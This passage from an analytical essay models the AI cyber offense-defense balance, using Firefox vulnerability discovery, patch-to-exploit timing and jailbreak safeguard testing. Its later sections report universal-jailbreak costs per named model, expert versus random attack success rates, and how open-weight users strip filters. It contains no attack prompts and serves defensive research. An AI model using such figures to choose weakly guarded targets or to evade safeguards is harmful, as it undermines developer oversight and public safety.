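| Firefox 159, late October 2026 | OpenAI's tools | 167 | Security fixes in one release |
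| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | New flaws OpenAI reported to Mozilla |

*AI Finds the Holes*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article, lists several similar surges at other companies. Microsoft released fixes for 208 CVEs on a single day in June, a record. Palo Alto Networks found 75 issues in its own products in one month, when it would normally find fewer than ten. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and logged 23,019 issues, by its own count.

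The Firefox numbers are hard to compare. Firefox 150's advisory grouped its 271 flaws into 41 CVEs. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla has since started to publish a separate advisory for each bug. It adds that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because software makers don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves. Counting advisories would show a fourfold rise between Firefox 150 and Firefox 159, even though the number of flaws fell. Mozilla also halved the time between releases, so the 167 flaws in Firefox 159 probably represent a faster pace than the 271 in Firefox 150.

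Mozilla said in October that it had shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same part of 2025, according to Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*. At 20 to 30 a month in 2025, that is at least 1,260 to 1,890 fixes in nine months. About 550 had shipped by the end of April, which leaves roughly 120 to 220 a month from May to October. If Mozilla counted the same way throughout, monthly fixes fell well below April's peak but stayed at about six or seven times the 2025 rate.

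That fall could have happened because fewer flaws remained, because the first sweep had found the easiest ones, or because engineers could not keep up April's pace. The rounds also used different models, so they did not repeat the same search. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more flaws in November, so the earlier searches had missed many, but that count does not establish what share of the original flaws remained.

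### New code and the stock of flaws

The zero-day model assumes a fixed number of flaws, with no new ones added during the search. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, took a similar view in April, writing that the defects are finite and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. His main reason is that people designed Firefox in modules so that others could check its correctness, which limits how strange its flaws can be. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that human experts can find and Mythos Preview can't, and the model had found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. Holley also says, according to Jacobs in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, that automated tools now cover the full space of such bugs, as far as Mozilla can tell.

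There is good evidence that software contains a large stock of old vulnerabilities. Mozilla's published sample of bugs includes one that had been in Firefox for 15 years and another that had been there for 20. Mozilla chose the sample somewhat arbitrarily, so it can't be used to estimate the average age of bugs. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, AI tools found flaws dating back to 2003.

New code is the difficulty. Suppose a program has $B$ flaws at the start of a month, the defender finds and fixes a share $f$ of them, and developers add $r$ new ones. Then

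$$B_{\text{next}} = (1 - f)B + r$$

and in the long run the stock settles at $r/f$. If developers add 20 flaws a month and the defender fixes 10 percent of the stock, the program ends up with 200 flaws. Raising the share to 20 percent brings it down to 100, but if developers also start to write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, it goes back to 200.

In the steady state the defender fixes $r$ flaws a month no matter how large the stock is. A program with a steady 20 fixes a month could therefore have 40 flaws left or 4,000. The ages of the fixed flaws would be more informative. If they are mostly old, the defender is still working through the backlog, and if they are mostly recent, it has caught up with new code.

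A defender can also reduce $r$ directly by checking code before users get it. If checks caught 80 percent of new flaws in the example, developers would add 4 a month, and the stock would settle at 40 instead of 200. In May, Mozilla planned to do this, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), and by October it was checking new changes.

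AI may push $r$ the other way. In a footnote to his April post, Holley warned that AI-written code could outgrow people's ability to understand it, so that the complexity of bugs rises at least as fast as the ability to find them. His claim that defenders can find every bug depends on this not happening. The claim is more convincing for a browser whose developers insist on code that people can understand than for a company that ships AI-written code without that requirement.

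### Whether searchers find the same flaws

The model assumes that attackers and defenders discover vulnerabilities independently, although overlap between their discoveries would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe left open how much the vulnerabilities found by automated tools overlap, but some data now exist.

Echo, a software security company, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the same versions of three open-source projects, with the same instructions and checks. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo cut the 446 initial findings to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false alarms and problems that an attacker could not reach. One of the 121 was found by all three models, 20 were found by two models, and the other 100 were found by only one.

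That is almost exactly what independent searches would produce. Suppose the projects contained 290 issues and each model had a 1/6 chance of finding any given one. On average, 101 would be found by exactly one model, 20 by exactly two, and 1 by all three. By this estimate, the three models together missed more than half of the issues. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how often they catch the same fish twice.

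The close fit is limited evidence, since two adjustable numbers have to match only three results. The estimate of 290 issues also assumes that every issue is equally easy to find. If a few are easy for every model and most are hard, the true total is higher. If each model specializes in a different kind of flaw, their findings would overlap little even if they had found nearly all the issues, and the total could be lower.

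The estimate can still be used in the zero-day model. The table assumes that there are 290 flaws and that all the searches differ from one another as much as Echo's three models do. Each new search therefore finds a sixth of the 290 flaws, including some that earlier searches already found.

| Searches each side runs | Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
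| 1 | 17% | 40 |
| 2 | 31% | 62 |
| 4 | 52% | 72 |
| 8 | 77% | 52 |
| 16 | 95% | 15 |

Growth in investment helps the attacker up to about four searches and the defender after that. But nobody has 16 models this different from one another. Running the same model again would presumably repeat more of its earlier finds, so a real defender would need more than 16 runs to get down to 15 zero days.

Some evidence suggests more overlap. *Examine Your Assumptions* (AI Central, 2026) reports that in August the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two severe flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, and that Wiz Research found the same flaws days later with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is a single case, and it made the news partly because the flaws were so serious. Searchers may overlap most on the flaws that matter most because they all examine the same important code,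 which would favor defenders more than Echo's average suggests.

People and AI tools also seem to find different kinds of flaws. In early data from the University of California, Berkeley, which etn.se's *Statistik* describes, AI agents reported classic website flaws much less often than people did, but reported many memory-handling errors. The data cover only 361 flaws, about 2 percent of the total, and probably miss many that AI found. If the pattern holds, a defender that relied entirely on AI would leave more website flaws for human attackers to find.

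Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, warns that people who use the same AI models share the same blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne, which connects companies with freelance bug hunters, so she has an interest in this conclusion. In the zero-day model, a shared blind spot does no harm, because a flaw that neither side can find is not a zero day. The blind spot becomes dangerous when one side gets a better AI model first, or when the attacker is a skilled person.

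### Effort and results

The basic model assumes that each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. Of the model's assumptions, this one fits the evidence worst. Mozilla had earlier tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on Firefox's code, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. Spending more on those models would mostly have produced more false alarms. The same kind of work found 22 security flaws with Opus 4.6 and 271 with Mythos Preview. Between those two rounds, Mozilla also improved the software that directs the models and tests their findings, so the change of model doesn't account for the whole increase.

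The returns also vary from one program to another. AI Central reports that a startup called depthfirst spent about $1,000 on computing to find 21 unknown flaws in FFmpeg, or less than $50 each. The research group Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser with GLM 5.3, without success, while a similar sum worked against Firefox. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe both experiments in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* and caution that better prompts or a stronger model might have succeeded against Chrome.

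Some defensive work removes flaws without searching for them. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, through one type of weakness. Mozilla changed the browser's design to block this way of escaping, rather than fixing each case. When it later read the logs of its AI searches, it found many attempts to escape this way, all of which had failed. In the model's terms, such a change reduces the number of flaws $N$, so one piece of work can make thousands of future searches useless to attackers and defenders alike.

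Searching for vulnerabilities still helps, though the returns probably diminish with any one model. A new model can make them jump again, possibly for the attacker at the same time. A curve fitted to Mozilla's results with Opus 4.6 would have underestimated the next round by a factor of about twelve.

### From discovery to repair

In the zero-day model, an attacker can no longer use a flaw once the defender knows about it. In practice, the attacker can use it until someone has repaired it and users have installed the repair. In the earlier example with 10,000 flaws, the attacker had 2,500 zero days when each side found 5,000. If the defender has fixed only 1,000 of its finds, the attacker has about 4,500 usable flaws. $D$ should therefore count the flaws that users no longer have.

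Mozilla fixed what it found, but doing so took code from more than 100 people and, by the company's account, long days over several months. It had advantages that other projects lack, including a paid staff, an existing system for testing bug reports and early access to the models. Holley told reporters that executives at other large technology companies expected to move thousands of engineers to this kind of work for months.

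Discovery seems to be outpacing repair in projects that rely on a few volunteers to fix flaws. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits ran models on 19 open-source projects in the first week of a program called Patch the Planet, and engineers had to check each finding before passing it to the projects' maintainers. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that 126 of the more than 23,000 findings from Anthropic's Project Glasswing had become published CVEs by the middle of 2026. More flaws than that may have been fixed, since publication lags and not every repair gets a CVE, but the gap shows that the number of findings is a poor measure of protection.

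Repairs can also help attackers, as Rescorla feared that announcements would. Because Firefox's code is public, anyone can see a fix before most users have it and work backward to the flaw. Ament and colleagues tested how serious the problem has become. They gave GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built a working attack on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours. (The experiments and preparation together cost more than $100,000.)

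If a fix becomes public a week before it ships and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for at least five days, plus the time they take to update. Mozilla now ships updates every week and keeps tests that could reveal a flaw private until the fix is out. According to Antipov, it also plans to release fixes for different layers of protection at different times. An attacker usually needs one flaw to break into the part of the browser that displays pages and another to escape the sandbox, so fixes published together would reveal at most one of the two.

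A layered defense changes the model's prediction. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of having a usable flaw in each of two layers has an 81 percent chance of having both, if the chances are independent. With a 30 percent chance in each, the chance of having both is only 9 percent. A second layer therefore helps little until the defender has found most of the flaws in each layer, then helps a lot. The latest attacks in Epoch's experiment also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which eight months of AI-assisted searching had not removed. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 after Epoch reported it.

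### Ways in that need no unknown flaw

The model measures success by the number of unknown flaws an attacker has, but attackers also use flaws that are already public. The security firm VulnCheck recorded when attackers were first seen using each flaw they exploited in the first half of 2026. Joos reports that about 23 percent of these first confirmed uses came on or before the day the flaw became public. The rest came afterwards, when the defender already knew about the flaw. Some of those flaws may have been used earlier without anyone noticing, so the true share of zero days is probably higher.

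Many attacks need no software flaw. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. So even a defender that found every flaw in its software would not reduce the attacker's success to the zero that the model predicts. It would also need faster updates, better control of passwords, and staff who recognize fraud.

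Searching for flaws also removes many that nobody would have used. VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Rescorla might see this as support for his view that most repairs prevent no attack, though the rate doesn't measure how many attacks there would have been if defenders had not looked. Defenders also don't know in advance which flaws attackers will use.

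### What attackers have done so far

According to Martin, by late September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Later reports are more mixed. AI Central cites a September report from Google's threat intelligence group, which found that attackers used an average of 11 zero days a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025, with 22 in August. The average rose by almost 40 percent, much less than the increase in patches at Mozilla, and one high month does not establish a trend. Better detection could also explain part of the rise.

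Attempts to attack the PHP flaws reached the millions in October, after the flaws became public, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. That figure counts attempts rather than successful attacks, and nobody knows how many used AI. Palo Alto Networks described a clearer case, in which one person used AI to break into a company's network in less than 10 hours. The security firm thought the same work would have taken several people about two weeks.

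Tests suggest that AI models are better at breaking into systems than at the later steps of an attack. In a study released in August, the Singapore security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested 10 leading models. All of them broke into the test system, which the company called a trivial task, but at least half struggled to consistently collect login details and move between machines. Horizon3, which sells automated security testing, found that 21 AI models fell for decoys such as fake login files 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for human hackers. Both companies sell defenses, and newer models may overcome these weaknesses.

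Defenders may also have had a head start. Anthropic and OpenAI gave software makers early access to their strongest models, while attackers had to rely on weaker ones or find ways to misuse the stronger ones. In the example with 10,000 flaws, suppose a defender uses a new model to find half of them while the attacker still finds 100 with older methods. The attacker's expected zero days fall from 99 to 50. If the attacker then gets the same model and finds 5,000, they rise to 2,500. Seeing few zero days while only the defender has grown is therefore very weak evidence about what will happen when both sides have. The head start may be short, since Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August and Epoch was attacking Firefox with it by the autumn.

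### Why organizations may slow defense more than technology does

In September, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave a reason to expect AI to favor attackers. According to Martin, Chismon started from the maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker's program either works or it doesn't, and automated tools handle such clear signals well. Defenders often have no such signal, because a network that nobody has broken into may be secure or may not have faced a serious attack.

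Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed attack usually has little effect on the attacker, but a patch that disables a company's remote access, or a firewall rule that blocks its sales system, does the same kind of damage as an attack. Someone therefore has to assess each action and take responsibility for it, and Chismon concluded that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. He proposed judging each automated action by its reach, impact, predictability and reversibility, and by how critical the affected system is, and recommended starting with low-risk jobs such as summarizing threat reports. He called safe autonomous defense an unsolved problem, which the NCSC is working on.

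Mozilla's experience only partly supports this argument. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, told Help Net Security that memory errors are especially easy to confirm because a standard testing tool either detects one or doesn't. Defenders looking for these errors therefore get as clear a signal as attackers do, and they can test on a private copy of the program without risking disruption to a live system. Chismon's argument applies much better to a hospital or bank that has to install Mozilla's update on thousands of working computers. AI might therefore speed up finding vulnerabilities far more than installing fixes, and how well people are protected depends on the slowest step.

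Equal access to AI therefore need not add equally to $A$ and $D$. If a new model makes attackers ten times as productive but lets a company install only twice as many updates, the company falls behind even though both have the same tool. Money can help, for example by paying for test systems and staff, but someone still has to take responsibility when an update goes wrong.

### Lohn's case against a single verdict

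Holley and Chismon both judge which side AI will help overall. Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that such judgments are less useful than knowing what shifts the balance. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors the attacker, nine that it favors the defender, and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict. He then considered how AI might affect each one and identified 44 expected effects, some of which help attackers and some defenders.

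Part of his reason is that the balance can mean several things. It might refer to the cost of attack and defense, the damage attacks cause, the power to threaten other countries, or the inconvenience of staying secure. These can move in different directions, and some are hard to measure. One earlier study found that estimates of the cost of an offensive operation vary by a factor of a million. His other reason is that policymakers want to push the balance toward defense whichever side is ahead, so they need to know which factors they can change.

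The evidence from 2026 fits his approach fairly well, with real advantages on both sides that don't cancel out. He lists the defender's need for reliability and its larger bureaucracy among the attackers' advantages, and both are central to Chismon's argument. The defenders' advantages he lists include control over the design of their own systems, which Mozilla used when it closed off a route out of the sandbox.

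However, a list of 44 effects doesn't show which ones are large, and Lohn calls his assessments preliminary. A security team choosing between more scanning and faster updates needs a rough idea of how the sizes of their effects compare. A simple model can help with that, even if it is wrong about the overall balance. For example, the stock equation shows why checking new code before release can be worthwhile even when thousands of old flaws remain.

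### Where the evidence falls on the curve

The discovery data don't show saturation. Firefox has had more of this kind of attention than almost any other program, and newer models were still finding dozens of serious flaws there after nine months. Echo's results suggest that three leading models together found less than half of the issues in the code they searched.

The rising phase fits better, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The model predicts that when both sides are far from finding every vulnerability, different tools will find mostly different ones and each new AI model will find many more. Both have happened. The model also predicts that attackers gain as both sides grow, but Google's count of zero days supports this only weakly. Attackers had worse tools than defenders for much of 2026, so the two sides did not grow equally that year.

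Firefox may be closer to the turning point than other software, if fixes fell after April because fewer flaws remained and not because Mozilla was short of engineers. Mozilla could test this by running the same model on the same code at regular intervals and reporting how many flaws each run finds and how old they are. Fewer finds in old code, along with few flaws in new code, would be the first good sign that a large program is nearing saturation. The 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found don't rule that out, because a better model can find kinds of flaws that earlier ones missed. But each such model also increases the number of flaws the defender has to find, so a program could be saturated against one generation of attackers but not the next.

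## Whether safeguards on AI models can cover every line of attack

Software has a large but limited number of flaws, whereas an AI model accepts almost any text, so its developer can't list the inputs that might defeat its safeguards. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a user can write $10^{100}$ different 20-word messages, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all are harmless, but some are *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse.

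Garfinkel and Dafoe's proof that growth eventually favors the defender requires defensive saturation, in which the defender covers the whole attack surface. No developer can test $10^{100}$ messages. But one repair can block many similar attacks, so saturation might take far fewer repairs than there are messages.

### Closing a fixed number of weaknesses

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Subhabrata Majumdar and Rajlakshmi Chavan study a defender that invests before the attacker responds. They begin with the simpler question of when repeated testing and repair will close every weakness in an AI system.

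Suppose a system starts with $N$ weaknesses. In every round, testers have at least a chance $\varepsilon$ of finding each weakness that is still open. Developers repair whatever the testers find, every repair works, and no later change undoes it. A particular weakness then survives $t$ rounds with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so the chance that any of the $N$ survives is at most $N(1-\varepsilon)^t$. To bring that chance down to $\delta$, it is enough to run

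$$t = \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.01, this is 1,382 rounds for 10,000 weaknesses and 2,533 for a billion. A hundred thousand times as many weaknesses take less than twice as long. Even if all $10^{100}$ messages were weaknesses, about 23,500 rounds would do.

That last number is absurd because the formula holds $\varepsilon$ fixed while $N$ grows. Testers who try inputs at random must cover about 1 percent of all the weaknesses in each round to have a 1 percent chance of finding a particular one. That takes 100 tests a round when there are 10,000 weaknesses and 10 million when there are a billion.

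The table covers the case where testers can run only one random test per round, so that $\varepsilon = 1/N$. Both columns give a number of rounds that is enough to close every line of attack with 99 percent probability.

| Weaknesses | Rounds if $\varepsilon$ stays at 1 percent | Rounds with one random test each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,382 | 138,000 |
| 1 million | 1,843 | 18.4 million |
| 1 billion | 2,533 | 25.3 billion |

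With a fixed testing effort, the number of rounds needed to find every weakness grows faster than the number of weaknesses. Majumdar and Chavan calculate that finding 10,000 weaknesses takes about 98,000 rounds on average. The last few weaknesses account for much of that total. When only one is left, finding it takes another 10,000 rounds on average, because nearly all tests land on weaknesses the testers have already repaired.

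### Repairs that cover many attacks

Far fewer tests are needed if each repair closes a whole family of attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, draws on 67 known techniques, which combine into more than 100 million different attacks. If each repair closed only one attack, random testing would need about 1.9 billion tests on average to close them all. If the attacks fell into 67 families of equal size, and repairing one member closed its whole family, the average would fall to about 320 tests.

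Real repairs lie somewhere in between. Timm and colleagues warn that attack techniques are often more effective in combination, so a model that resists each one separately may still fail against several together. Families of attacks also differ in how easy they are to find. If only one test in a million hits a particular family, testers will need a million tests on average to find it, however quickly they deal with the others.

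Some evidence suggests that protection generalizes. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 of these attacks against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none worked reliably. The two companies can't have blocked 100 million attacks one at a time, so their safeguards must block many attacks that nobody has tried. But the test doesn't show saturation. The 1,500 included 1,000 chosen at random, and the lack of successes among those is compatible with up to about 0.3 percent of the 100 million attacks, or 300,000, still working.

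A developer may also be satisfied with leaving a few weaknesses open if attackers are unlikely to find them. Suppose there are $N$ equally common families of attack, the defender has run $D$ random tests, and an attacker makes $A$ attempts, also at random. A share of about $e^{-D/N}$ of the families is still open, so the attacker's chance of success is roughly $A$ times that share. Holding it to $S^*$ requires

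$$D^* = N \ln\left(\frac{A}{S^*}\right)$$

With 10,000 families of attack, 1,000 attempts by the attacker and a tolerance of 10 percent, the defender needs about 92,000 tests. Doubling the attempts adds only about 7,000 tests, much as adding one bit to an encryption key offsets a doubling of the attacker's guesses. Doubling the number of families doubles the number of tests. For a guarded AI model, then, an increase in the families of attack could be a much bigger problem than an increase in attempts.

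The formula favors defenders too much if attackers know where to look. Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 worked reliably on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an experienced tester chose 500 attacks, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. The expert's success rate was about 12 times the random rate on Grok and 26 times on Gemini. Developers can hire experts too, and Timm and colleagues found that the expert mostly did better in the same places where random testing had succeeded. Cheap random tests can therefore show a developer roughly where its safeguards are weak.

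### A surface that keeps growing

New models accept longer inputs, read documents and use other software, and each of these abilities allows attacks that weren't possible before. Majumdar and Chavan extend their model to an attack surface that grows without limit. As long as testers keep a real chance of finding each weakness and repairs last, the defender will eventually close any particular attack, and all attacks up to any given length. Yet there may never be a moment when no attack is open.

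A defender can keep a promise to fix every problem eventually and still never be safe. Suppose the possible attacks form an endless numbered list, and the defender closes one per round, in order. Attack 500 is closed from round 500 onward, and the same holds for any other number. But at round 500, attack 501 and everything after it are still open, and some attacks remain open after every later round too.

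The number of open weaknesses depends on how quickly new ones appear. If the same number appears each round, the number open settles at a fixed level, as it does for software flaws. If the attack surface grows by a fixed percentage $g$ each round, and testers find a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the open weaknesses each round, the open share settles at $g/(g+\varepsilon)$. With both rates at 1 percent, half of all weaknesses stay open. To bring that share down to a tenth at the same growth rate, testers would have to find 9 percent of the open weaknesses every round. If testers don't increase their effort as the surface grows, $\varepsilon$ falls and the open share rises toward 100 percent.

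An AI model's attack surface also depends on how people use it. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) models a company that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it. With deployment $x$ and defense $D$, the probability of a breach is $x/(x+D)$. This is the Tullock function with deployment in place of the attacker's investment, so keeping that probability constant requires defense to grow in proportion to deployment.

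Choi then considers an attack surface that grows faster than deployment, with $x^\beta$ in place of $x$ and $\beta$ above 1, because attackers can probe many entry points at once and need only one of them, while the company has to protect them all. With $\beta = 1.5$, a company that deploys ten times as much AI needs about 32 times the defense to keep the same breach probability. If it chooses the best level of spending by weighing the cost against its expected losses, it buys less than that, and the breach probability rises by a factor of about 1.8. Choi doesn't estimate $\beta$ from data, so the model doesn't establish whether companies' attack surfaces grow this way.

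Unlike a country, which can't shorten its border, a company can also reduce the area it has to defend, for example by limiting which files an AI agent may open. In Choi's model, more capable systems come with wider access, which raises the damage from a breach. When breaches are expensive, the company may therefore deploy less AI as systems improve, until they are productive enough to be worth the risk. This effect disappears if the company can use the better system without giving it more access.

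### Whether repairs last

The results for testing and repair all assume that protection is never lost. This is fairly reasonable for a web browser, because programmers can see which lines of code a change affects. But training changes all of an AI model at once, and nobody can tell by inspecting the model which earlier repairs it has weakened. Majumdar and Chavan cite research by Qi and colleagues showing that further training can disrupt a model's earlier safety training.

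Safeguards can stay incomplete even if updates rarely reopen closed weaknesses. If testers find and close 1 percent of the open weaknesses each round, and each update reopens 0.1 percent of the closed ones, the open share settles at about 9 percent instead of zero. With 10,000 weaknesses, about 900 would still be open, however many rounds the developer ran.

A new model could reopen far more weaknesses at once. Timm and colleagues tested successive models from three companies. The number of the expert's attacks that worked reliably for biological weapons fell from 10 on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5. The newer model did no better in the other four areas (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats), and random attacks succeeded more often overall. None of the attacks worked reliably on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors. These counts don't show whether any particular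 weakness returned, but they do suggest that strong protection can carry over to a new model. One likely reason is that developers can keep some safeguards, such as input and output filters, outside the model.

Majumdar and Chavan suggest that developers store every attack they have repaired, along with a set of harmless requests. Each update would have to block every attack and allow every harmless request, so a developer couldn't pass by blocking everything. This is sensible but requires many tests, because an AI model can respond differently to the same input. To be 95 percent confident that an old attack now works less than 1 percent of the time, a developer needs to see it fail about 300 times in a row. With 10,000 stored attacks, that is 3 million tests for each update. The tests cover only the stored attacks, so variations on them might still work.

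### Making attacks not worth the effort

A developer that can't close every weakness may still be able to discourage attackers. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the attacker and the defender race to find a weakness. If the defender wins, it repairs the weakness before anyone has used it. If the attacker wins, it has access until the defender notices and repairs the damage. The attacker gives up once

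$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c}$$

Here $m$ is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses, $\mu$ is the rate at which it repairs them after a break-in, $v$ is what access is worth to the attacker per unit of time, $r$ is the rate at which the attacker finds weaknesses per unit of effort, and $c$ is the cost of that effort.

In a numerical example, the attacker stops trying once the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates reaches 4. If both rates are 1, the attacker wins half of the races, and doubling both is enough to deter the attacker. If a more capable model makes access 100 times as valuable, the threshold rises to 400 and the defender needs both rates to be 20, ten times as fast as before. The required speed therefore grows only with the square root of the value of access, as long as the defender improves both discovery and repair. If it can improve only one of them, that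 rate has to grow 100-fold.

This is one of the more hopeful results for defenders, but it assumes an attacker that weighs costs against benefits, and a terrorist group might keep trying at a loss. Fast repair also helps little when the attacker needs only one answer, because cutting off access afterwards doesn't take the answer back.

### Measured costs of defeating safeguards

Evaluators measure how strong safeguards are by how much work it takes to defeat them. They usually look for a *universal* jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests. Expert testers found one in every system they tested for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. They needed 10 minutes to do so for one leading system, but over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

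The same tests show that the protection is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, compared types of request, companies, and models with open and closed weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Timm and colleagues measured cost in dollars in mid-2026.

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection | Source |
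|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | Davies |
| Latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | Davies |
| Open and closed weights | One fifteenth of the effort | Full effort | Davies |
| Models tested in July 2026 | $58 (Grok 4.5), $278 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | None found (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol) | Timm and colleagues |

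The dollar figures are the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more but can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards. So "none found" means that common, cheap attacks failed, which is consistent with the institute's finding that experts with enough time had always succeeded. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because the automated scoring missed about 24 percent of the successful responses that human reviewers identified.

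Open-weight models are a special case because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, and users can turn off the filters around the model. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, the attacker keeps searching after the defender has stopped, so the protection in downloaded copies can only get worse as new attack methods are developed.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a test of advanced science questions with their resistance in a public competition to attack AI agents. The scores explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building and testing them, and that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if the filters around it don't improve as well.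 Timm and colleagues also attribute the strongest results to developers' effort, citing more than a year of work on several layers of protection.

These measurements cover only the attacker's side of the required-defense curve. The evaluators don't report what the developers spent to raise the attack time from ten minutes to seven hours. The curve rises slowly if a developer doubled its spending to get that 40-fold increase, and steeply if it spent 100 times as much.

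Computing power should be the easiest defensive spending to measure. A developer can let a model reason for longer before it answers, or have another model check each request. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, but they ran Grok and Gemini only at the highest setting, so their results don't show how large the effect is. If each doubling of defensive computing power doubled the attacker's cost, the required defense would grow in proportion to the attacker's budget. If each doubling quadrupled that cost, the required defense would grow only with the square root of the budget. Either way, the developer pays for the extra computing on every request, including harmless ones, while attackers pay only for their own attempts.

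### Sharing signals between attack surfaces

The difference between 10 minutes and 5 hours suggests that protection against one type of request does little for another. Bono's model in *The Adversarial Discount* shows why this might become a serious problem as the number of attack surfaces grows. Suppose a defender has a fixed capacity to process warning signs of an attack and divides it equally among $N$ surfaces. Each surface gets a smaller share as $N$ rises. However, a warning on one surface may also help the defender detect attacks on the others. If $\gamma$ is the fraction of its value that carries over, the useful signal on each surface is

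$$\frac{s}{N}\left[1 + \gamma(N-1)\right]$$

where $s$ is the total capacity. The table shows Bono's measure of the balance, on which a value below 1 favors the defender, before either side has started to use AI. The example starts at 0.2 for a single surface.

| Surfaces | No sharing ($\gamma = 0$) | 10 percent | 50 percent | Full sharing ($\gamma = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
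| 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Without sharing, the defender's advantage disappears after a few attack surfaces, and the defense on each one eventually has almost no effect. With full sharing, the number of surfaces doesn't matter. Even a little sharing limits how far the balance can shift toward the attacker. At 10 percent sharing, the ratio never goes above 2.

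This result is about the effect of one more unit of spending, and the total risk still grows with the number of surfaces. If each surface has a 0.1 percent chance of a breach, the chance that at least one fails is about 10 percent with 100 surfaces and 63 percent with 1,000. To hold this total risk steady against an attacker whose own use of AI doesn't change, the defender's use of AI has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of surfaces with full sharing, and with the square of that number without sharing. If monitoring is automated and its capacity grows with the number of surfaces, the required level of defense stays about the same with full sharing and grows only in proportion to the number of surfaces without it.

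Sharing may also change how attackers behave. Bono argues that an attack across many surfaces leaves more clues for the defender to connect, so beyond some level of sharing, attackers do better with simpler attacks on a single surface. Attackers who care a lot about their target would probably switch to simpler methods rather than give up.

If we treat each type of dangerous request as a surface, developers seem to have plenty to gain from sharing signals between surfaces. Many of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked in three or more of the five areas that Timm and colleagues tested, so a developer that detects such an attack in one area learns something useful about the others. Yet Grok 4.5's protection improved only for biological weapons.

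## When the developer builds the possible attacker

Every model so far assumes that each side pays for its own effort and that the attacker wants to do harm. These assumptions are safe for a missile salvo or a gang of hackers, but less safe when the possible attacker is an AI system that the defender trained. Money spent on making the system more capable can also improve the tools that check it, and a developer that trains the system well may end up with one that doesn't want to attack anyone.

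### Spending that strengthens both sides

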